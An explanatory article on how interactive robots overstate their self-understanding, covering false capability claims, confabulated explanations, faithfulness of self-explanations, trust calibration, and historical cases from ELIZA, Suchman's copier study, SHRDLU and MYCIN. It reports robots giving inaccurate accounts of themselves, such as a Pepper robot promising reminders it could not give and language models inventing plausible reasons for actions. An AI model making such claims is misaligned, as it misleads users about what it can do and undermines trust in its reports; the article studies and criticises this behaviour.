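# Overstated self-understanding in interactive robots, and how to show users where a robot's explanations end

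## What it means for a robot to explain itself

In robotics, a self-explanation is anything a system says or shows about its own abilities, reasons or workings. Both a robotic vacuum cleaner's error beep and a spoken account of why it stopped count. Many robots now explain themselves in open conversation, because a language model, a program trained on text to continue text, produces their speech and often their plans. There is also official interest in more such explanations. The *IEEE* entry on the European standards site StandICT.eu describes P7001, a transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, using the example of a care robot. When the robot does something odd, its user should be able to ask "why did you just do that?"

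Suppose a robot drops a cup of water it is carrying to a hospital patient, and the patient asks why. The robot answers, "The cup was wet and slipped. I know you're thirsty, so I'll bring another one and hold it more tightly." A nurse might say the same, but whether the robot's answer is true depends on things the patient cannot see, such as whether the robot can detect water on a cup or grip harder. If it can do neither, its answer is an example of overstated self-understanding, in which a system's words, form or conduct give the impression that it knows more about itself or its situation than it does.

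### Three claims in one answer

The promise to hold the next cup more tightly implies that the robot can do so. If its gripper always closes with the same force, the promise is a false capability claim, which is a system's statement that it can do, or has done, something it cannot do. The definition includes claims about past actions because "I have told the nurse" misleads in the same way as "I can tell the nurse". In one real case, a Pepper robot in a care setting promised medication reminders that it could not give.

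When the robot says it dropped the cup because the cup was wet, it is making a claim about why it acted as it did. That claim may be based on a sensor reading. Or the language model may have been given only the fact that the robot dropped the cup, and produced "wet" because people often mention wetness when they write about dropping things. In that case the answer is a rationalisation, an account composed afterwards to make an action sound reasonable, without access to what caused it. A rationalisation can still be true, and the cup may well have been wet. The problem is that the robot would have given the same answer if the cup had been dry.

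When a robot tells a patient "I know you're thirsty", it is claiming to understand something about the patient. The sentence might be based on a remark the patient made a minute earlier, a drinks schedule, or only the usual wording of polite sentences about water. Robots can also seem to understand people without speaking. Malle, Fischer and colleagues give the example of gaze in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*. Between people, following someone's eyes signals shared attention and an understanding of what the speaker means, but a simple algorithm can produce the same movement in a robot that has no concept of either. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman attributed the wider impression of understanding to the fact that machines react to people, use language and have workings people can't see.

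The patient can check some of this. They know whether they are thirsty, and can say no if the robot is wrong. They can't check the robot's promise until the next cup arrives, which is acceptable with water but much less so with medicine. But they can't tell whether the robot's explanation for the drop is right by watching or listening to the robot.

### Coverage, depth and faithfulness

A robot's explanation reaches its limit when the robot has no more information about itself from which to answer. That limit depends on what the robot records and which records reach the component that generates the explanation. For example, a cup can slip because the grip was weak, the cup was heavy or its surface was slick. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, found in simulation that a classifier can separate these causes almost perfectly using force readings from the wrist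 and gripper, but only poorly using camera images. A language model that receives only the images therefore cannot reliably explain why the cup fell, even though the robot's other sensors recorded the information needed to do so.

Coverage is the range of questions about itself that a robot can answer, and for some robots it is narrow. The kitchen assistant in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) can answer questions on seven topics, including a failed grasp, an object out of reach and a request for an action the robot does not have. It can answer "Why didn't you put the bowl in the box?" but not a question about what it would do if the bowl broke.

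Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, sorted 1,893 questions that people would ask household robots into 12 categories. Just under a tenth were why-questions. Questions about what the robot had done and what else it could do were more common, and people gave the most importance to questions about how it would handle difficulties ("What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?"). Each kind of question needs its own data. To say whether a cup was too heavy, the robot needs its load limit; to say what it will do the next time it drops something, it needs a description of its recovery routine. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without such data, a language model may confabulate, filling the gap with plausible text. Users may then get no sign that the robot lacks the data, whereas a robot with a fixed list of answers shows them where its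 coverage ends by having no answer beyond it.

The depth of a robot's explanation is the number of successive "why" questions the robot can answer. Suppose a robot drops a cup and can explain what happened using a trace, a stored record of the steps its program took. It can say that it dropped the cup because its grip force was too low for the cup's weight, that the force was too low because the program used the setting for empty plastic cups, and that the program used that setting because the camera software labelled the cup as empty and plastic. It can't say why the software chose that label, because the label came from a neural network and the trace records only the label, not how the network produced it. The robot also can't say why empty plastic cups have that setting, because an engineer chose the number and left no note explaining it.

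The robot can reasonably stop after three answers. People's explanations of their own conduct also run out, often sooner. It becomes a problem if the robot gives a fourth answer anyway, or if the patient assumes from three good answers that the robot could give a fourth.

A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people. They describe a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on example explanations, writes text about it. The training favours text that sounds right, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the decision. A robot whose language model comments on the work of a separate arm controller has much the same problem. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an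 Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, include among the risks of letting language models explain robots that the account may convince the listener without reflecting the system's internal reasoning.

The patient therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful from how it sounds, and neither can an expert. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the process well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the system will do in similar cases, as a faithful one should. If water made the cup slip, the robot should manage a dry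 cup of the same weight. If it drops that one too, this counts against the explanation. Passing the test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing is against it. For example, wet cups may also tend to be full, and then "it was wet" would predict the drops fairly well even if the real cause was the weight.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or kind of input. The same question applies to explanations that come from a trace. They have an advantage over those composed afterwards, but the trace may lack the step that mattered, and a language model that rewords it for a patient may add a reason that wasn't in it.

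A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A robot with a short list of prepared topics may have narrow coverage and little depth but be faithful in everything it says. A robot that speaks through a language model can give an answer to almost any question, and to the tenth "why" as readily as the first. Its coverage and depth then seem unlimited to the user, who cannot see how much of what it says is based on information about the robot.

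### From fluent talk to assumed skill

The patient comes away from the exchange with a mental model, a user's working picture of what a robot perceives, knows and can do. Nobody can use a robot without one. The patient needs it even to decide whether to reach for the cup or wait for the robot to set it down. This model is often wrong. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) uses Thellman and Ziemke's term "perceptual belief problem" for cases where people's beliefs about a robot's perception and cognition don't match its actual capacities.

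Talk adds to this mismatch because human abilities usually occur together, so people reasonably infer other abilities from speech. Someone who can clearly describe how to hand a full cup to a frail person has very probably done it, and certainly knows what a cup is. When people see one skill, they assume the simpler skills it would require in a human and the skills that usually accompany it, a habit Malle and colleagues call "expanded inferences". In their example, a robot may be able to tutor a child but unable to recognise that the child is choking on a toy. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes a special case, the fallacy that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. In a robot, describing a handover and performing it are separate abilities, and better language does not improve the robot's grip. A language model has learned how people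 write about handing over cups, while the handover itself depends on sensors, motors and the program that controls them.

Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa found in *Perceived Robot Capability* that people thought a talking robot was more physically capable of doing chores than a silent one, though speech added no physical ability. Appearance has a similar effect. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a robot's looks as a promise about its abilities and intelligence. He adds that when people hear a machine has performed one task, they tend to assume it is competent in the whole area.

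This makes self-explanation an awkward remedy for inflated expectations. Malle and colleagues worry that a robot able to explain itself would appear extremely sophisticated, so users might take detailed reasons as a sign of self-awareness and reasons tailored to them as a sign of care. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the dropped cup could therefore correct the patient's beliefs about the robot's grip while leading the patient to overestimate the robot in nearly every other respect.

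### The cost of trusting too much or too little

Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a system as much as its performance on the task in question warrants. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, describes trust as having high functional specificity when it follows the capabilities of particular functions instead of the machine as a whole. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has seen a robot grasp reliably and assumes that it will also hand things over safely. A handover also depends on the other person's hand, so a good record with cups on a table is weak evidence that the robot will hand one over safely.

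Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A patient may distrust the robot and still use it because no nurse is free, so asking people how much they trust a robot cannot replace observing what they let it do.

Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is overreliance, from disuse, which is neglect or underuse. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of too much trust. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Users of a robot that overstates its abilities can also rely on it too much, but the function they rely on may never have existed. For example, a patient who wrongly believes the robot would notice a fall may leave the alarm button in a drawer.

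Disuse is less noticeable. Lee and See report that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought. The patient who decides after one wet floor that the robot is useless, and will not let it fetch a blanket, gives up help that may work well. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that this error sustains itself, because people who expect little of a robot rarely use it and so never find out what it does well.

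They also hold that the two errors are not equally serious in physical interaction, because overestimating a robot can lead to contact the person did not expect, while underestimating it leaves useful abilities unused. That seems right for a moving arm, but less obvious for a robot that can reliably call for help, since a person who doesn't use it may be left lying on the floor. A general warning doesn't correct either error well. If the robot starts every reply by saying it may be mistaken, the patient cannot tell that its grip is unreliable but its alarm is reliable, and has some reason to stop using both.

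## ELIZA and the Xerox copier: machines that seemed to follow their users

People can come to believe that a machine follows what they say or do even when the machine does very little. Two early cases, neither involving a robot or a language model, show in detail how this happens. One is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. The other is a Xerox photocopier from the early 1980s, which engineers had fitted with a program that gave on-screen instructions.

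### How ELIZA built its replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to hold typed conversations in ordinary English. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping to dispel the impression that it followed what users said. He expected readers who saw the procedure to think they could have written it themselves.

Suppose a user typed "It seems that you hate me". ELIZA scanned the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords, so the program ignored most of what people typed. Here it found "you". Each keyword had a list of templates, and ELIZA tried them until one fitted. One template for "you" fitted any sentence in which "me" came after "you", and it cut this sentence into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rule attached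 to the template then joined the phrase "What makes you think I", the third piece and the word "you", and ELIZA printed "What makes you think I hate you".

In Weizenbaum's notation, the template is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The rule for the reply is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third piece of the user's sentence, in this case "hate". Neither depends on what the third piece means, so a user who typed a nonsense verb instead would have got an equally smooth answer.

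A few additions made the replies less mechanical. Weizenbaum ranked the keywords so that the program could pick the more promising of two. He ranked "everybody" above "I", for example, because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. Given "I know everybody laughed at me", ELIZA could then reply "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of repeating the sentence back. According to *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), if no template for a keyword fitted, the program moved on to the keyword with the next highest rank. If the sentence had no keyword, ELIZA printed a stock remark or went back to something it had stored earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA responds by asking whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend the user mentioned near the start. The program had found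 no keyword and fell back on an old sentence, although the reply reads like a therapist making a connection.

ELIZA also seemed to talk about itself. When the user in the sample wrote that ELIZA was not very aggressive, it replied "What makes you think I am not very aggressive". The "I" came from a rule that swapped first-person and second-person pronouns, so everything ELIZA seemed to say about itself was the user's own claim repeated back. ELIZA had no information about itself and could not explain any of its own behavior.

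A team found ELIZA's original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running on a restored version of the time-sharing system that the program first used. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that, with the script from the 1966 paper, the program followed the published conversation except in two places. The recovered version lacks one type of rule that the published script uses. The close match is good evidence that the famous conversation came from rules like the ones above and not from a tidied transcript.

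### What the users supplied

Weizenbaum kept ELIZA's keywords and rules in a separate script, so the same program could play different roles. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to talk by turning their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without appearing stupid. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats.

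Weizenbaum stressed that it is the speaker who makes that assumption. The speaker wants to feel heard, and protects that feeling by crediting the other party with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. He also found that ELIZA performed best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, so part of the illusion was in place before the conversation began.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman later pointed out that DOCTOR's short answers helped it seem to follow its users. In conversation, people leave out what they think is obvious to both sides, so a remark without elaboration suggests that its meaning is obvious. Suchman (1985) argues in *Plans and Situated Actions* that users who got an odd reply from DOCTOR therefore looked for the psychiatric intention behind it. She also mentions reports of people who typed to ELIZA for some time believing that a colleague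 was answering. These reports are anecdotes, so they don't show how common the mistake was.

If silence about its reasons helps a program seem to understand, then a program that needs its users' corrections has to give up that silence. Weizenbaum reached this conclusion himself, in a passage that Suchman quotes. He had so far designed ELIZA to conceal its lack of understanding, but to get the information it would need to repair a misunderstanding, it would have to reveal that it had misunderstood. Weizenbaum regarded this switch as a precondition for effective conversation between people and machines, because a user who believes that ELIZA has understood "boat" has no reason to explain what a boat is.

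Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely, and that whether a given level of understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation. A misunderstanding could pass without consequence for DOCTOR's users because they had no task to finish, but it could stop the copier's users from making the copies they wanted.

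### The help program and what it could detect

Suchman came to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1979 as a doctoral student. Some time later, customer service managers from the company's main development site visited because customers were complaining that a large new copier was "too complicated". Xerox advertised the machine with a figure in a white lab coat and the assurance that users need only press the green button. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of the book that grew out of her thesis, Suchman recalls persuading her colleagues to install one and film co-workers trying to use it. Scientists and engineers struggled too, so she concluded that the trouble came from users' unfamiliarity with this machine, not a general lack of technical skill.

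Her colleagues then built a program to coach users through the job, which they called an expert help system. Users first filled in a form on the screen, entering whether the original was bound, whether they wanted two-sided copies, and how many they needed. The program used the answers to select a plan, which was a list of steps, and presented it as a series of screens with text and drawings. Each screen ended with an action that the copier could detect, such as closing a cover or pressing Start. When the copier detected that action, the program showed another screen.

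The program chose which screen to display by working backwards from the end of the plan. If printing was not complete, it checked whether everything that printing required was in place. If something was missing, it displayed the instruction for the earlier step that would supply it. This let users skip anything they had already done. When one pair began a job again with a different setting, the program went straight to the Start button, as one of them had predicted. It must have looked to them as if the machine remembered their first attempt, but the program had no history of what they had done. It had checked that a cover was closed, and it could not detect whether there was a document on the glass.

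The same pair later tried the job a third time, when they had already made the loose-leaf copy that the machine needed for the next stage. The program again displayed the instructions for copying a bound document. One user expected it to carry on "after it realizes that we've done all that". When nothing happened, they opened and shut part of the copier, hoping this would signal that they were done. They got past the problem only by returning to the form and changing their answer to show that the original was no longer bound.

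Suchman filmed people using the help program for the first time, often in pairs. Two people working together have to tell each other what they think is going on, so their talk gave her a running record of how they understood the machine, without an interviewer asking. She divided her transcripts into four columns. The first held what users said and did that the machine could not detect, which included nearly all their talk, pointing and puzzlement. The second held the few actions it could detect. The third showed what the machine displayed or did, and the fourth gave the designer's reason for it. Everything that passed between the people and the machine was in the two middle columns.

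### A wrong action that looked right

To copy a page from a book, users had to lift a large hinged section of the copier called the Bound Document Aid, place the book on the glass underneath, and slide a smaller document cover over it. Several users mistook the hinged section for the document cover and pushed it down. The table shows how one pair made this mistake, using the four columns of Suchman's transcripts.

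| What the users said and did | What the machine detected | What the screen showed | Why the program showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They read the instruction and decide that the hinged section is the cover | Nothing | Place the original on the glass and slide the document cover left | The plan requires a closed document cover before printing |
| They push the hinged section down | The hinged section is closed | Pull the latch and raise the section | A bound original requires an open section |
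| They conclude that they must have closed the cover correctly | Nothing | The same instruction | The section is still closed |

One of the two had noticed the word "left" in the instruction, which didn't match pushing something down. The other admitted to having "just banged it down". But the screen had changed, and they took this to mean that the machine had accepted their action and was ready for the next step. It had actually sent them back to the previous step. This was partly bad luck, since according to Suchman, closing the hinged section was the only wrong action at that point that would have produced any response. If the screen had not changed, the pair would have had a reason to look again, because users generally take a lack of response to mean that they have not finished.

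Even when users noticed that they were reading an old instruction, they found it hard to tell why it had returned. A person who repeats an instruction usually means that you should do the step again or that you did it badly. People don't normally repeat an instruction because you have just undone the step, so users' experience of conversation didn't help them understand the loop. The pair in the table eventually went through the steps again, looked more closely at the words "document cover", and found the right part.

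Another pair stayed in the loop for longer. After checking that they had followed every instruction, one of them decided the copier was supposed to continue by itself, and they waited. When it didn't, she went back to the screen for an explanation. The designers had given a purpose for each instruction, and here it was "To enable placement of the bound document on the glass". She took this to mean that their document was badly placed and that the machine wanted them to move it. As Suchman notes, this assumed the copier could see how a document was positioned, which it couldn't.

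The sentence she read correctly explained why anyone would raise that part of the copier, but it was the wrong explanation for why the instruction had appeared at that moment. It had appeared because the part was closed. The program had just checked this, and a screen saying "You have closed the Bound Document Aid, which needs to stay open" would probably have ended the confusion. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could already explain itself from a record of its steps. The copier's designers had instead written their reasons in advance, for any user on any occasion, and a user in trouble read one of them as a comment on her own case.

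A better explanation based on the program's own checks would not have helped in every breakdown. One user wanted four copies of a document with several pages. On older copiers people fed pages one at a time, so she put only the first page in the automatic feeder, despite the instruction to load them all. The copier detected paper and made four copies. "So it made four of the first?" she asked, looking at the screen, which showed that the copies were ready. She took that as a yes, removed the first page and put in the second. But the program could not finish the job until she emptied the feeder. It detected paper there and kept displaying the instruction to remove the original, while she waited for it to start on page two.

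Suchman calls this a garden path, because each response encouraged the user to go further in the wrong direction. The copier could detect paper in the feeder but not how many pages she meant to copy, so the program had no way to recognize her mistake. The only evidence of it was the question she had asked aloud, which the copier couldn't pick up.

Sometimes the machine seemed to answer such a question. One user read that she needed the Bound Document Aid, and just as she began to ask where it was, the screen changed to a picture of it. The transcript shows her question in the first column and an apt answer in the third, but the two were unconnected. The screen changed because of a timer-like delay while the copier set its controls.

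These cases show how a false impression of being followed can arise, but not how often it does. Suchman chose tasks that had already given new users trouble, and she called her method a kind of uncontrolled experimentation. Still, the loop with the document cover appears on at least three of her tapes, so it wasn't limited to one pair of users, and the people she filmed included eminent computer scientists. In 2007, Suchman judged that her analysis applied equally to the latest conversational interfaces, but she based this on her own sense of the field, not on repeating the study with new machines and users. A robot with a camera and a microphone can pick up much of what went into her first column, so new recordings are needed to learn how many of these breakdowns would still happen with such a robot.

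### Why a machine seems like someone to talk to

Suchman traced the idea that people interact with computers, rather than just use them as they use other tools, to three properties of computers. One is that they react immediately. Earlier machines ran jobs in a queue and returned the results later, but an interactive computer responds to each action. Its reactions also suggest a purpose, because they are plainly designed and not random. In the copier, this property made a change of screen look like approval.

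People also increasingly control computers through language instead of levers and buttons. Suchman thought that words mattered more than voice. Synthetic speech might make people more likely to believe that a machine understands them, but it would not increase what the machine could understand. Nothing the copier's users said aloud had any effect on it, yet they still treated its written instructions as replies.

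The third property is that people can't see how a computer works. Even experts cannot describe what a whole computer does by listing the small events inside it, so they speak of what "it" is doing. Treating the machine as though it had intentions is also convenient, because a user who assumes that a sensible designer built it can predict much of what it does from common sense about people, without learning about the mechanism. Surprising behavior can then strengthen the impression of a mind, since people are used to not fully understanding one another.

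The phrase "self-explanatory machine" came to have two meanings. Designers had long wanted tools that anyone could work out how to use just by looking at them, as a handle shows where to grip. In this older sense, the designer provides the explanation through the machine's design. Computers brought a second sense, in which the machine would explain itself roughly as a person does, by understanding what the user is doing and giving reasons for its own behaviour.

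The two senses are easy to confuse. Printed instructions can't adapt to the reader as a good human coach can, and a computer that shows each instruction at the right moment seems closer to the coach. Suchman describes one program, WEST, that made real progress in that direction. It coached children playing an arithmetic game by comparing each move with the one an expert would have made. But every move in the game went through the keyboard, so the program had a complete record of the play. The copier program received only a few signals about a job that people did mostly with their hands, eyes and voices. Robots usually work in settings more like the copier's than the game's. The copier program explained itself in the older sense, through text its designers had written, but its users often thought it was explaining itself in the newer sense.

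### Whether a machine should talk like a person

Researchers disagreed about what to do. Philip Hayes and Raj Reddy, in a 1983 article that Suchman discusses at length, wanted computers to converse as much like people as possible. The skills they listed for this included coping with fragmentary sentences, checking that the intended meaning had been understood, and explaining the system's "abilities and limitations, actions and the motives behind them". No system had most of these skills, but Hayes and Reddy thought each was nearly achievable for restricted subjects. They observed that people misunderstand each other all the time and usually clear it up in a short exchange. Computers could not take part in such an exchange, so a small misunderstanding could make the whole conversation fail.

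But in 1968 W. C. Watt had described what he called the habitability problem. Once a computer shows some elementary ability with language, users tend to assume that it has sophisticated abilities too. Hayes and Reddy accepted that this was a difficulty and proposed that the system should have ways of handling input it did not fully understand, make these visible to the user, and steer the conversation back to subjects it could deal with.

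M. Fitter drew nearly the opposite lesson in 1979. He thought the natural language for talking to a computer was one that made plain what the person and the machine both understood, though English might be natural between people. It should let users see the procedures behind it and not lead them to expect "unrealistic powers of inference". R. Nickerson had argued in 1976 that the right model was a person using a sophisticated tool. He preferred the word "user" to "partner", because partners have goals of their own and computers do not share in a conversation on those terms. He also saw advantages in this difference, such as being able to interrupt a computer without offending it or keep it waiting as long as you like.

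Both sides wanted users to know what the system could not do. They disagreed about whether it should tell them in fluent conversation, which leads people to expect too much. Suchman's tapes raise problems for both positions. The copier understood no English, and people still supposed that it had followed them, so replacing English with a more restricted language would not have been enough. To start one of Hayes and Reddy's clarifying exchanges, the machine would have needed some sign that clarification was due, and in the garden path it had none.

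Suchman leaned towards showing users how a system differs from a conversation partner, though she saw that this is hard to reconcile with describing computers as if they had intentions. A designer who presents a machine as an intelligent assistant has a reason to hide its workings.

Researchers have since applied the argument to robots. In *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots*, Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward (2020) report the recommendations of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in 2019. They advise designers to shape users' expectations deliberately through a robot's looks, voice and behaviour, since people will otherwise form their own, perhaps from science fiction films. Some parts of a robot work much better than others, so designers may also need to limit the abilities it displays to keep a strong part from leading users to overestimate the rest. They use the term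 "habitability gap" for when a system becomes harder to use as it becomes more flexible.

The advice has a drawback, as Marge and colleagues acknowledge, because the qualities that attract people to a robot may not be the ones that make it work well for them. They also report that people offered free conversation often settle into set phrases and a few routines that reliably work, so regular users might lose less than it seems if a robot had a narrower way of talking. Newcomers would lose more, since they don't yet know the phrases. For a robot whose speech comes from a language model, following the advice would mean limiting the part that works best, which a designer with a product to sell may be reluctant to do.

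## SHRDLU and MYCIN: explanations read from a record of the program's steps

ELIZA had no information about itself, and the copier's help program displayed reasons its designers had written in advance. By the early 1970s, some programs instead kept a record of their steps and looked up the answer there when a user asked "why?" Two of these programs were SHRDLU, a simulated robot that moved toy blocks, and MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections.

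### SHRDLU's tree of goals

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970 and described it in his thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). Users typed English sentences to a robot that had a hand and an eye and moved blocks and pyramids around a table. The robot existed only on a display screen. Others in the laboratory were building mechanical arms that moved real blocks, but Winograd said in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002) that his own work never involved one.

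SHRDLU carried out a command by splitting it into smaller goals. To grasp a block, it first checked whether the hand was already holding something and, if so, set a goal of getting rid of that object. Then it checked whether anything was standing on the block and, if so, set a goal of clearing the top. Clearing the top meant moving each object somewhere else, which required grasping it, so the program often used its grasping procedure in the middle of a grasp. The result was a tree of goals, with the user's command at the top and small hand movements at the bottom.

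The program stored only the larger goals in this tree, such as putting one object on another, and discarded the hand movements. With each stored goal it recorded the start time, the finish time and a reason, which was the name of the next stored goal up the tree. If the goal came directly from a command, the reason was instead a fixed symbol meaning "because you asked me to".

In the thesis's sample conversation, the user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. One of the red blocks is a small cube with a green pyramid on it, and the pyramid has to go first. From the top down, this branch of the tree contains the following goals:

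1. Stack up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube.
2. Put the red cube on a large green cube.
3. Clean off the red cube.
4. Get rid of the green pyramid.

The user later asks why SHRDLU picked up the pyramid, and it prints "To get rid of it". The user keeps asking why, and each answer comes from one line higher in the list: to clean off the red cube, to put it on a large green cube, to stack up the three blocks. At the fifth "why", no higher goal is left, so the program finds only the fixed symbol and prints "Because you asked me to".

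The last answer is true only because Winograd set up the program so that every goal at the top of the tree came from a command. SHRDLU could therefore infer from the lack of a higher goal that somebody had asked. If a robot could also start jobs on a timer, the same rule would sometimes give a false answer.

SHRDLU answers "How?" by going down the tree and listing the goals directly below the one the user asked about. For building the stack, these include putting a large red block on the table, letting go of it, and putting a large green cube on it. If the user asks about a goal at the lowest level, there is nothing below it to list, and the program prints "I can't analyze how".

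SHRDLU could describe how it had built a particular stack, but not how it built stacks in general. To do that, it would have had to read its own programs and put them into English, which Winograd left for future work. Questions about its abilities raised the same difficulty. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, SHRDLU found no example in the scene and printed "I don't know". When the user then told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed and printed "I can't". Testing an ability by trying it does no harm on a screen, but it is a poor way for a robot to learn whether it can carry a full cup to a patient.

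### What SHRDLU's good answers left out

SHRDLU's answers about its actions are faithful because the goal it names is the one that led to the action. It also doesn't give reasons for actions it never took. When the user asks why it dropped a particular block, it searches its memory, finds no such event and prints "I can't explain a non-existent event".

This was easier on a screen than it would be on a real table. Winograd assumed a robot eye that supplied the size, colour and position of every object, and a block always ended up where the program put it. A robot with a real arm may record that it put down a cup when the cup had slipped. Its answer to "why?" could then describe its goals correctly but be wrong about what happened.

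The thesis credits SHRDLU with "some understanding of its own motives", and people reading the conversation could easily have agreed. SHRDLU did signal some of its gaps, as when it interrupted the user at the word "steeple" because the word wasn't in its dictionary. But the conversation gave readers little idea of how narrow the program was. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd recalled working through the dialogue line by line. SHRDLU would probably answer a question close to one in the dialogue, but there was only some chance it would answer others. Nobody had tried to get the program to a point where "you could actually hand it to somebody" to use.

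Winograd blamed this on the pressure to have something to demonstrate. He thought artificial intelligence had suffered from "Potemkin villages", programs that looked good in a demonstration but had too little behind them to work more generally. Speaking to Vendelø nine years later, he described the MIT laboratory as a place where people built things to see what they did, and where the most respected members were virtuoso programmers. Such a laboratory had little reason to find out how SHRDLU would handle a stranger's questions. The five answers about the pyramid don't show this either, since they concern only one pyramid and one stack.

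### One rule in MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors diagnose and treat bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge came from experts and was written as if-then rules, most of which included a number for the strength of the conclusion. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify it, then for the facts those rules needed, asking the doctor questions along the way.

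At any question the doctor could type WHY instead of an answer. In an example from Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then prints the rule it is trying to use, Rule 37, which amounts to this:

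> If the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test), is rod-shaped and can live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

The printout separates the three conditions that MYCIN has already established from the one it has yet to establish, so the doctor can see what the question is for. If the doctor asks WHY again, MYCIN prints the rule one level up, which uses the category to work out the organism's identity.

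The HOW command traces a conclusion back to the rules and answers behind it. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites another rule, which supported that conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.8 and the main alternative with 0.2. When the doctor asks how it established that the organism is Gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered. A doctor who had entered the wrong test result could find the mistake this way.

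MYCIN read these answers from what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. For each goal, the tree held the questions MYCIN had asked, the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. MYCIN could therefore explain why it had not done some things. To explain why it had ruled out streptococcus, for example, it looked for rules that would have led to streptococcus and reported what had prevented it from using them.

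"Why?" can mean several things. Scott and colleagues had MYCIN begin each reply to WHY by restating the question, for example as "WHY is it important to determine the category of ORGANISM-1?", rather than try to work out which meaning the doctor had in mind. MYCIN could not explain why infections caught outside hospital point to the Enterobacteriaceae, but a doctor who wanted to know that could at least see from the restatement that the program was answering a different question.

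### The reasons GUIDON needed

William Clancey ran into those unanswered questions while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected the job to be fairly simple because MYCIN already produced explanations, and he reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that he was surprised by how little they could help a student.

One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline builds up in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of this information. The program could faithfully report that it had used the rule, but it could not justify the rule.

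Tetracycline affects teeth in much the same way from one child to the next, so MYCIN could give good advice without information about that effect, and the experts who supplied the rules weren't careless to leave it out. Doctors often work in a similar way. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, many couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they had consciously taken. Such reasons may be medically sound, but they are rationalisations and don't describe how the doctor actually thought.

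A justification can also be useful but wrong. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, and they remembered it by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, though the sign is still valid.

Even MYCIN's accurate reports of its steps could mislead a student. The program printed all the conditions of a rule in the same way, although the authors had included them for different purposes. For example, one rule applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The authors assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age limit to avoid a pointless question, but a student could mistake it for medical evidence. The numbers were also hard to interpret, because in many rules they combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it was to consider the disease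 when choosing a treatment.

The order of MYCIN's questions could be even more misleading. If a doctor asks about alcohol before steroids, there is probably a medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order they were entered. It would consider alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was 543. But the order of the conditions within a rule was often deliberate. The rule's author might have put meningitis before bacterial infection as part of a strategy for reaching a diagnosis. MYCIN had no record of that strategy, so its explanations could not show a student which parts of the order were worth copying.

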